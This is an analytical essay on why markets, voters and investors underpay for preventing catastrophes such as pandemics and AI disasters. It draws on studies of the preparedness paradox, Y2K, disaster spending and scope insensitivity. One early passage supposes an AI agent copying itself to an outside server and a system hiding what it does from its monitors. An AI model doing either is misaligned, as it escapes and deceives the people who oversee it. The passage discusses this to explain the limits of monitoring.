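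Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports that some rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after releasing the model. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority. A smaller share answered "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, which suggests that the researchers were most worried about neglect of the largest risks. Their opinions are evidence against the idea that the market already provides enough safety research, though they can't establish how much more a developer should spend.

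Fear of extinction does not necessarily make a developer slow down. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that may still build AI if they think a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but wants any other measures to slow development to apply to the whole industry. That position is sensible for any one company, but if every developer takes it, none will slow down until a government or an agreement forces them all to.

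### The safety that developers do pay for

Developers nevertheless have commercial reasons to pay for a good deal of safety. A bank won't let an error-prone AI agent move money. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. A developer that makes its models more reliable can win those customers, and other companies already sell tools that help.

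One company's bad reputation can also spread to its whole industry. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators realised that a careless competitor could ruin them all. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing details emerged, other operators pressed both companies to settle. The industry set up an institute to inspect plants and a mutual insurer that covered only the institute's members. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself, although federal regulators could still close a plant that ignored its peers.

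Some AI developers have accepted setbacks before any comparable disaster. By November 2026, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*. The delay is evidence that competition doesn't always override caution, but the request for mandatory checks suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

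These pressures work best when customers suffer the harm themselves, and often enough to notice which developer is worse. They are weaker when the harm falls on other people. A customer who uses a model to help design a virus, for example, has no reason to complain about the developer. Reputation also works partly by making an industry learn from its accidents, as the nuclear operators did, but no industry could learn from an accident that caused human extinction.

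Some of the safety that customers pay for probably reduces the largest risks too. A monitoring tool that catches an AI agent deleting a company's files might also catch one copying itself to an outside server. The overlap is probably smaller for a system that can hide what it is doing, because it would seem to its customers to work perfectly.

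## Why prevented disasters earn little credit or payment

Even a customer who wants protection against a catastrophe can rarely tell whether it worked. If a city buys a system for detecting new viruses and no pandemic starts in the next ten years, the system may have stopped one, or there may have been none to stop. People often conclude that the preparation was needless, a tendency called the preparedness paradox. For example, governments restricted the pollution that caused the ozone hole and acid rain, but in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that neither had ever been much to worry about, since people no longer talked about them.

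### What ten quiet years can show

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a company sells a safety measure that may cut the chance to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% (0.99^10) if the measure does nothing and about 95% (0.995^10) if it works. After ten years without a disaster, a buyer who started out giving the measure a 50% chance of working should therefore raise that only to about 51%.

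It would take about 138 years without a disaster to raise that buyer's confidence in the measure to 67%, and about 585 to raise it to 95%. A disaster in the first ten years should lower that confidence from 50% to 34%, even though a measure that works exactly as advertised still leaves a 5% chance of a disaster in that time. An honest seller can therefore lose as much credibility through bad luck as they would gain from about 130 years without a disaster.

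This buyer at least knows that the danger is real. Someone less certain might start with three equally likely possibilities:

| Possibility | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and the measure halves it | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The danger is real and the measure does nothing | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| There is no danger | 33% | 35% | 42% |

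The reasoning behind the preparedness paradox is therefore partly right. Quiet years are some evidence that a measure works, but stronger evidence that there was nothing to prevent. The mistake is to treat them as proof, when ten quiet years have raised the probability that the sceptic is right only from 33% to 35%. If a measure removed the danger completely, we could not tell its success from a false alarm, however many quiet years followed.

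This is a serious problem for a company that raises money in stages. In the example from Kerr and his co-authors, one good test result raised a project's chance of success from 1% to 10%, but a year without a disaster raises confidence in the measure only from 50% to 50.1%. The company has to show progress in other ways, such as laboratory results or sales. But its customers have no better evidence than its investors that the measure works, and a subscription to something that has never visibly done anything is easy to cut from a budget.

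### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, organisations around the world paid programmers to find and correct the faults. The research firm Gartner estimated the cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the money was well spent.

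Those who think it was wasted point to countries that did much less. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent little, but they also had few serious failures. Many small businesses that had not prepared avoided serious failures too. The economist John Quiggin has argued from such comparisons that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

The best evidence that the year 2000 computer problem was real comes from failures that people saw. By 1997, cash registers at a Michigan grocer were crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000, and the grocer sued the supplier. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its factories as a test, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Some faults survived the repairs. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly classed more than 150 of them as having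 a low risk of a baby with Down's syndrome.

Chrysler's test is much better evidence than the quiet New Year because it showed what one system would have done without repair. It did not show that such failures would have spread or brought down a power grid. The comparison with Italy suggests that at least some of the money was wasted, but it probably exaggerates how much. Countries that spent little often relied less on computers, and they used software that its makers had already corrected because customers elsewhere demanded it. Early work on critical systems was probably worth the cost, but much of the late checking of minor ones probably wasn't.

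Programmers were paid to fix the Year 2000 problem because everyone knew the deadline and a customer could see the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. A company that sells protection against an engineered pandemic can't offer customers a date or a similar test. It may also have to persuade people who remember the Year 2000 problem as a false alarm.

### What people learn from near misses

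Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose a serious near miss has a 20% chance of happening each year, and an effective measure would halve that chance too. The chance of ten years without a near miss is then 11% if the measure does nothing and 35% if it works. A clean record is therefore more than three times as likely if the measure works, compared with 1.05 times for disasters.

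People often treat a near miss as a success. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. They rated a manager whose mission escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose mission went smoothly, and higher than one who made the same decisions but whose mission failed.

Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later found that a near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they see it. People who heard that earlier hurricanes had left a house unharmed were less willing to protect it. The effect reversed if they also heard how close the damage had come, for example that a fallen tree had just missed the house.

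The same event can support both readings. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. One person may conclude that human judgment catches such errors, and another that the world was lucky Petrov was on duty. The hurricane experiments suggest that only the second would want to spend more on prevention. But they mostly measured hypothetical choices, so they don't show how much a government would spend after such a scare.

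### How American voters responded to disaster spending

Governments are often the main customer for prevention, so it matters whether politicians gain anything from buying it. The best-known evidence suggests that they don't. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined data from more than 3,000 American counties on the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness included flood control and training for firefighters.

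Counties that receive a lot of relief may differ from others in many ways, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at different elections, after removing national swings. They counted spending in the three years before each election and adjusted for disaster damage and the governing party's previous vote in the county.

Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on them. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, at a cost of about $27,000 per additional vote. The government's priorities matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

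Healy and Malhotra also estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than that, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less today. Allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear a year, each cycle's saving is worth about 68% of the one before, and the total is about $15 for every dollar spent.

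The often-cited $15 figure is uncertain. Given the margin of error in the 0.105% estimate, anything from about $3 to $27 would be consistent with the data. The figure is also an average for past projects, and governments presumably chose many of the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would save less. Even $3 would be a good return, however, and Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending $1 more per American could be worth about $4 billion.

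It is less clear that voters ignored preparedness because its benefits are invisible. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris won none, although its results were visible. Voters may therefore have been rewarding personal payments and ignoring public goods of every kind. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went directly to them.

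Healy and Malhotra found little support for some other explanations. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem was not just that a later president got the credit. Voters also rewarded larger projects no more than small ones.

More recent evidence on whether voters reward prevention that reaches households is mixed. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) examines a Mexico City programme that helped households cope with water shortages. The party responsible had more support in neighbourhoods that received the programme than in similar ones that did not. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* examines a Californian policy that temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires. Incumbents saw no overall gain, but they gained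 modestly where few people had previously had trouble with their insurance, perhaps because a temporary measure seemed adequate there.

A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of Californian voters, including many who lived far from the rivers, approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. Differences between the two survey questions exaggerate the fall.

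### Surveys that find more support for prevention

Election results don't show what voters wanted. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. When respondents had to choose a priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also supported prevention.

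The survey then described a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor was 9.9 percentage points higher if the money went to prevention, and 1.5 points higher if it went to relief, than if the governor had not increased spending. In a 2023 follow-up, people again put prevention first, although support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points.

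People can approve of prevention in a survey without committing to anything, so Gilens and his co-authors looked for real votes. They found 11 disaster-prevention proposals that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all proposals that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. With so few cases, the difference means little, since one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Some of the votes also followed recent disasters. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters care only about relief.

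Other surveys find a more even split. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. In an experiment in *Prevention or relief?* (2026), Americans read about a fictional community threatened by a flood. They did not support relief more than prevention, and they favoured prevention when the residents were uncooperative.

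Bechtel and Mannino also found that experiencing a disaster did not seem to make people want to prepare for the next one, whether experience was measured by people's own accounts or by records of disasters where they lived. More patient people were more willing to invest in preparedness, and so were people who learned that a flood-control project was cheap or effective, whatever their political party. This last result is encouraging for anyone selling prevention, because sellers can inform customers about a product but can't make them more patient.

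Politicians may misjudge their voters. A 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that Americans wanted more spending on both preparedness and relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises the study, reports that state legislators responded to what they thought voters wanted but were still more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness. Nicholas Short, who worked on the 2021 survey with Gilens, now urges officials to spend more on prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he says a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is clearly explained. Many spending plans would fail at least one of these conditions.

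The surveys and the election results can both be right. Survey respondents knew exactly what the governor had done, but most voters never hear about a new drainage channel. They hear about relief because it follows a disaster that was in the news.

### Judging effort without seeing results

Voters who hear about preparedness still have to decide whether it works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, tested how much this matters in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. Each candidate was randomly described as having worked on either preparedness or relief, and as having done so effectively or ineffectively.

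Participants gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts. But when they learned that preparedness had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Over six rounds, those who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed also became more willing to reward the effort itself. This is the most direct evidence that people undervalue prevention because they doubt that it works. But showing people that prevention worked is a limited remedy, because real voters would have to find out for themselves what Hartmann could simply tell participants.

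Distrust of politicians could have the same effect. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model fully rational voters who know that the government spends too little on prevention but would still punish a politician who spent more. Hartmann explains that voters would do this because a corrupt politician can profit from a prevention project whether or not anyone needs it.

Suppose one town in ten needs a levee, and only each town's mayor knows whether that town does. Of 100 mayors, 80 are honest and build one only if the town needs it, while 20 take bribes from builders and always build one. On average, 28 towns get a levee, and 20 of those have corrupt mayors. A voter who sees a new levee should therefore think there is a 71% chance that the mayor is corrupt. An honest mayor who wants to be re-elected may decide not to build a levee even if the town needs one.

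UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes research that fits this model. In that research, voters were less willing to support prevention if politicians seemed to benefit from it. However, Hartmann found no sign that corruption explained the doubts in Malawi. The model may apply better to companies, since those that sell protection profit from alarm.

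### Credit inside companies

Managers also tend to reward people who solve a crisis more than those who prevent one. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. A project leader at one company admitted to being promoted for rescuing troubled programmes, and people promoted this way tend to favour others like themselves.

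Repenning and Sterman describe a "capability trap", in which a company becomes too busy fixing breakdowns to prevent them. In their example, managers want six more hours of production from each worker per week. Workers free up two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. Output rises at once, so the managers conclude that people had been slacking and that pressure works. Machines start to fail months later, and the managers respond with more pressure.

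The chemical company Du Pont was in this position in 1991. It spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Staff built a game in which players ran a plant and saw the effects of cutting maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

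BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had already seen this happen in the game and did not give up. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. Members of one team had known for eight years how to stop the refinery from burning off butane. When they did it, the change cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

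These cases are success stories, some of the figures come from people who ran the programmes, and the plants that volunteered may have had better managers. But the cases show that a company can learn to value prevention when failures are frequent. A refinery with hundreds of pump failures a year can soon see whether maintenance is helping, while a laboratory trying to prevent its first pandemic has no earlier failures to compare against.

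### Why fire protection and cybersecurity sell

A market for prevention can exist even when customers can't see the disasters it prevents. Companies sell fire protection and cybersecurity on a huge scale, although most of their customers never experience the disaster they paid to avoid. Gartner put worldwide spending on information security at more than $200 billion in 2025.

One difference is that fires are common. At a risk of 1 in 300 a year, 10,000 houses will have about 33 fires a year, or about 17 if a device halves the risk. A year with 17 fires is about 130 times more likely if the device works than if it does nothing, so the maker can learn more from one year of sales than the buyer in the earlier example could in centuries. No single homeowner can see the difference, but an insurer can, and can charge less for houses with the device.

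Cyberattacks are also frequent, and a company that hasn't suffered one usually knows of a competitor that has. A company can hire specialists to try to break into its systems, then fix the weaknesses they find. The test shows what an attacker could have done, much as Chrysler's clocks showed what would have happened in 2000.

Laws and business partners also create demand for protection. A hotel owner who is certain the building will never burn down still has to install alarms to be allowed to open. A software company may have to pass a security audit before a bank will buy from it. These customers don't need to believe in the danger or see that the protection worked, because they get a permit or a contract in return. But they may buy whatever satisfies the inspector, even if it does little to stop a fire or an attack.

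Companies selling protection against extinction can't count on frequent disasters to create demand, but governments and large customers can set rules before anything goes wrong. The American policy on DNA screening sets such rules for suppliers to federally funded researchers. Most fire safety rules came after fires, however, and it is harder to win support for a rule against something that has never happened.

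### Paying after the results are in

Retroactive funding means paying for a project after judging its results. A funder announces that it will reward useful work in some field, and people start projects hoping to earn the money. Unlike in an advance market commitment, the funder doesn't have to describe the product beforehand. This helps when nobody yet knows what the best product would be, but it makes payment less certain for the people doing the work.

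Founders also need money to start. They can raise it by selling investors impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for a project. If the project goes well, a funder buys the certificates from the investors. As with a government's promise to buy masks, the funder has to offer more if investors doubt it will pay.

The largest trial of retroactive funding has been in software. In January 2024 Optimism, a blockchain network, divided 30 million units of its own currency, worth roughly $100 million at the time, among 501 projects. Most provided things like programming tools and teaching materials for users of such networks. Trials of impact certificates have been much smaller. In 2015 the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace spent a few thousand dollars on certificates for small projects, such as a blog post about donation matching. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander and the team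 behind the prediction site Manifold ran a $20,000 round for forecasting projects.

Unlike these trials, a related experiment in England had to put a price on harm that did not happen, because it paid investors for preventing crimes. In 2010 investors put up £5 million to help men leaving Peterborough prison after short sentences. The men had 9% fewer new convictions than comparable prisoners from elsewhere, and the investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year. A similar scheme at New York's Rikers Island jail did not reduce reoffending, and Goldman Sachs lost part of the money it had lent.

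Peterborough's results could be tested because reoffending is common and there were other prisoners to compare. A claim to have lowered the risk of extinction can't be tested this way because there is no second world to compare with ours. If a funder waits ten years before judging the measure in the earlier example, the funder's confidence in it rises only from 50% to 51%. The funder must then base its payment on almost the same guess that a donor could have made at the start.

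By waiting ten years, the funder does learn whether a team built the mask it promised, what the mask costs and whether hospitals bought it. Retroactive funding can therefore move the risk of backing an incompetent team from donors to investors, but neither group can learn from it how likely the disaster was.

### Investors who share the gains but not the harm

Impact certificates could also encourage dangerous projects. Suppose a $1 million laboratory project has a 90% chance of doing $10 million of good and a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $200 million of harm. On average, it does $11 million more harm than good. But if a funder will pay $5 million for a success, investors can expect to get back $4.5 million on average, and they lose only the $1 million they put in if there is an accident.

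Shareholders in ordinary companies are in a similar position, because they can't lose more than they invest. Certificates would bring investors with the same limited losses to charities, which now have no investors seeking a large payout. These investors would be most attracted to projects that might do enormous good, some of which could also do enormous harm.

The funder could reduce the problem by paying only what a project was worth when it began, counting everything that might have gone wrong. The laboratory would then get nothing even if it succeeded, and investors who expected this would stay away. But the funder would have to judge the risk of an accident after seeing that none had occurred. People in the space-mission experiment did badly at a similar task, giving a lucky manager nearly full credit.

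Investors could instead put down a deposit or buy insurance against the harm. That would work for modest accidents but, like liability, not for a pandemic, because nobody can post a large enough deposit to cover one. A funder could also refuse to consider whole categories of risky work, which is cruder but doesn't require anyone to judge luck fairly.

### Paying for something measurable

A funder who can't measure prevented pandemics could pay for something that should help prevent them, such as faster detection. If cases of a new virus double every four days, detecting it after 18 days instead of 30 avoids three doublings, so authorities would face an eighth as many cases when they began to respond.

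A funder can test a company's detection system every month, without waiting for a pandemic. An inspector could secretly add harmless genetic material to a city's sewage and see how long the company takes to report it. Finding nine samples out of ten is about 40 times as likely for a system that catches 90% of them as for one that catches half. Ordinary outbreaks of influenza or measles would provide further checks. An investor paying in stages could base each payment on the results, and a government could write required results into a contract.

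This solves much of the payment problem for products with one clear job, such as air filters and protective masks. It works less well where people can adapt to the test. A company could tune its system to the kind of genetic material inspectors use, and someone designing a virus could try to make it unrecognisable to the system. Funders can make cheating harder by changing the samples and keeping them secret, but they can only test for threats somebody has thought of.

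The payment also covers only one part of the protection. A system that finds a new virus in 18 days will save few lives if the health department takes another month to act.

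## Why very large harms fail to move investors and buyers

People often pay little more to prevent a large harm than to prevent a much smaller one of the same kind, a tendency called scope insensitivity. A company that can prove its virus detector works may therefore be unable to sell it by pointing to the scale of the danger. Scope insensitivity weakens the main advantage that existential-risk mitigation has over other good causes, which is the number of people it could help.

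### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The standard demonstration came out of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon expected the authorities to price the harm to wildlife using contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something nobody sells, and it hired researchers to test the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people at two shopping malls what their households would pay, through higher prices, for wire-net covers to keep migrating birds out of waste-oil ponds. Some people read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000.

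The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. Few households could spare the $8,000 that a hundredfold increase would require, but Desvousges had expected the amount to rise enough for the survey to pass this simple test. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on how it makes them feel, which doesn't depend on how many other birds there are.

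Critics pointed out that Exxon faced a large claim for damages and stood to gain if surveys like this looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, says the company did not influence the choice of studies or how they were run, but Desvousges thanks Exxon staff in the preface for "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research". Critics also objected that the team left out 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or rejected the question. Other ways of cleaning the data led to much the same result.

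The wording of the questionnaires may have mattered more, because they also described the birds as a share of the whole population. Even 200,000 birds was only about 2%, so all three numbers could have seemed small. Each person also saw only one number, whereas shoppers can usually compare options. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson, who had worked on Alaska's own survey of the spill, listed more than 30 studies in which people offered to pay more for larger benefits.

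Nobody in the bird study had to pay, either. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared stated amounts with real payments, in which the typical overstatement was 35%. But discarding such surveys also carries a risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* warns that ignoring the value people place on things they never use could greatly understate a loss. The bird study is best read as evidence that people can ignore scale, especially when they have nothing to compare, but not that they always do.

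### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a method that the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed for finding out how people think about human extinction. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the gap was larger between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Those who chose the second gap regarded extinction as uniquely bad.

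In Britain, only 23% did. The share rose a good deal when the researchers changed the wording, and a survey in the United States produced a similar pattern:

| What people read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
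| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants will have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the victims and forget about the future unless reminded. The results for zebras and sterility support this, because the immediate suffering is less vivid in those cases. However, the American result for sterility could be due to chance. Some of the increase in the last two rows may come from people giving the answer that the text seemed to suggest.

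The majority's answer to the plain question is arithmetically correct if only people alive today count. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion, so the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dying is larger than the gap between 80% dying and extinction. In the bird study, by contrast, people barely distinguished between numbers that were a hundred times apart.

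The result also matters less to a seller than it might seem. A customer deciding whether to buy a protective hood wants to stay alive, and the hood is worth as much to them whether the virus would otherwise kill 80% of people or all of them. The result matters more for donations to work that would prevent only extinction. Among 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Either that belief led them to the cause, or they learned it from others after joining.

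Schubert and his co-authors found the same pattern among Oxford students, but no independent team seems to have repeated the comparison. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) shares an author, Caviola, with the earlier study and replicated only the simpler finding that most people consider extinction bad. Between 66% and 70% of its American and Chinese participants did, compared with 78% of Americans in the earlier study.

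### How likely extinction would have to be

Americans want far more spent on preventing human extinction than they think is spent now. In a survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median participant thought 11% of the world's income should go to prevention and guessed that 2% does. About 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. The 11% is higher even than the average in Jones's simulations, 8.1% of GDP, which many economists would find startling.

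This enthusiasm was weaker when people had to choose between issues. Another group of Americans ranked eight issues, and on average they put preventing extinction sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. A founder who asks the public whether preventing extinction is important will therefore get very encouraging answers but learn little about what people would give up for it.

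The ranking was low even though the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. They thought the chance would need to reach 30% and 40% respectively before preventing extinction became the top priority. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. The 5% may not be a settled belief, however, because only 3.1% of people in an earlier study by other researchers expected extinction within 100 years.

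In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues tried to make people take the scale of extinction into account by having some participants first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the chance of extinction they would require from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as education than other participants did.

In the other experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training changed neither the required chance nor the priority, so a short lesson like this does not seem a promising way to sell prevention. It also lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, which if anything weakened the case for prevention by their own standards.

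### Small chances and insurance

People also respond inconsistently to small probabilities, even when the harm is only to themselves. In laboratory auctions that McClelland, Schulze and Coursey described in 1993, participants bid for insurance against losing money. When the chance of a loss was 1%, some people bid nothing and others bid well above the average loss. Few bid close to the average loss, which would be about 40 cents if the possible loss were $40.

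Real insurance customers make both mistakes. The economist Justin Sydnor found that American homeowners were paying about $100 a year to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500. Only about 4% of them made a claim each year, so the extra cover was worth about $20 a year. Yet many Americans in flood-prone areas have no flood insurance, and those who buy it typically keep it for only two to four years. A few years without a flood may persuade them that they don't need it, just as a decade without a disaster can make any preparation look wasteful.

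Kremer and Snyder's work suggests that sellers of prevention lose revenue when customers believe in different levels of risk. But everyone in the auctions knew the odds, and the results suggest that customers would split into two groups even if they agreed on the risk. Better information alone might therefore not produce a large market.

The protective hood from the earlier example guards against a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which many people would treat as zero. The seller could instead point out that the risk over 50 years is about 1 in 2,000. In a 1978 study of seat belts by Paul Slovic and his colleagues, 39% of people who read about the risk over a lifetime of driving said they would wear a belt more often, compared with 10% of those who read about the risk of a single trip. People's stated intentions are weak evidence of what they will buy, but describing the risk over a longer period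 is honest and costs the seller nothing.

### Investors who pay to do good

Investors might be better than mall shoppers at judging quantities, because they compare numbers for their work or their savings. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Investors Care about Impact?* with members of a Dutch association for private investors. Each member chose repeatedly between two funds with the same past returns and risk, one of which also reduced carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers raised or lowered the fees until they found how much more the investor would pay for the greener fund. They then invested €1,000 for each of 10 randomly chosen participants according to their choices, so the answers could cost participants money.

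Investors in one study were willing to pay an average of €42.49 for a fund that saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide and €48.78 for one that saved 5 tonnes. That is 15% more for ten times the benefit, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants had seen the tonnes translated into trees and air travel, and 95% could later recall the exact figure. They understood that saving 5 tonnes would do more for the climate.

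A similar test, with participants from the same investors' association, compared funds that differed in past returns instead. Participants would pay €12.82 for a fund that had beaten the alternative by half a percentage point a year and €121.22 for one that had beaten it by 5 points. These amounts are almost exactly in proportion, so investors can take a tenfold difference into account when it concerns their own money.

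Experience with impact investing did not make investors more sensitive to the amount of carbon. Heeb and his co-authors repeated the experiment with 118 dedicated impact investors, people who invest partly to do good. Their median household wealth was between €1 million and €10 million, and many had taken courses in impact investing or joined networks devoted to it. They would pay €48.38 for half a tonne and €49.64 for 5 tonnes. The version of the paper published in 2023 reaches the same conclusion about both groups of investors.

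People were somewhat more sensitive to the amount saved when they could compare funds directly. Private investors who saw both green funds side by side would pay €31.09 for half a tonne and €40.07 for 5 tonnes, or 29% more. Others compared the half-tonne fund with one that saved a tenth as much, and they would pay €36.89 for the half-tonne. Investors would therefore pay more for the same half-tonne when it was the larger of the two savings. Heeb and his co-authors think investors pay for the good feeling of making the greener choice, which economists call "warm glow".

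This gives fund managers a reason to offer funds that save very little carbon. At the time, a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide in the European Union cost about €25 to €30. If saving a tonne costs a manager €25, the half-tonne fund costs €12.50 to provide and brings in €42.49, a profit of about €30. The 5-tonne fund costs €125 and brings in €48.78, a loss of about €76. Showing investors the funds side by side doesn't remove this incentive, because they will then pay only €9 more for savings that cost the manager another €112.50.

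The same calculation could discourage a fund from backing a company that prevents pandemics. If investors get as much warm glow from owning shares in a company that makes recycled shoes, the fund can sell them those shares instead and avoid the slow trials and uncertain demand that come with pandemic prevention.

### Labels with one leaf or five

Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues (2026), in *Financing Climate Protection*, ran a similar experiment with 1,219 German retail investors. Each person valued two green funds, one of which saved ten times as much carbon as the other. On average, they would pay about 20% more for the fund that saved more. This is better evidence than the Dutch experiment that investors care a little about the amount, because it had more participants and two answers from each. It is an exaggeration to call the average investor "insensitive", but the word does describe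 the 41% of those reading the figures as plain text who would pay exactly the same for both funds.

The researchers showed other participants a label with up to five green leaves. A strict version gave the weaker fund one leaf and the better fund three, while a loose version gave them three and five. The table shows how people's payments responded to the tenfold increase in carbon savings:

| How people saw the information | Paid the same for both funds | Paid more than twice as much for the better fund |
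|---|---|---|
| Loose label | 43% | 9% |
| Plain text | 41% | 14% |
| Strict label | 33% | 21% |

A strict label therefore helped, but a loose one seems to have been worse than no label. One likely reason is that three leaves look like much more than one, while five look like only slightly more than three. Even with the strict label, four in five investors would not pay twice as much for ten times the benefit.

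Investors also tended to feel better about a fund with more leaves, and would pay more for it, even when it saved no more carbon. A fund company that designs its own label therefore has good reason to make it award leaves generously. But when two groups saw the same number of leaves, the group whose fund saved ten times as much carbon would pay more.

Heeb and colleagues suggest stating benefits in money and designing labels so that the most beneficial funds also give investors the most warm glow. Two other experiments they cite provide some evidence for using money. Investors in those experiments did pay more for larger benefits, which were donations to charity that they could compare directly with what they were paying.

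Either remedy would be hard to apply to extinction, because nobody can measure how much a company lowers the risk. A regulator could test how fast companies detect viruses and award leaves for speed, but that would only help investors compare detection companies with each other, not with a company that makes air filters.

### Who would behave differently with a better sense of scale

Scope insensitivity can't explain why investors who want only profit don't pay for prevention, because they give no weight to lives saved. Suppose two companies each need $10 million. One makes acne cream and will return $30 million, and the other makes a vaccine that will save a million lives and return $29 million. An investor who fully understands what a million deaths means, but has a duty to earn as much as possible for pension savers, would still choose the acne cream.

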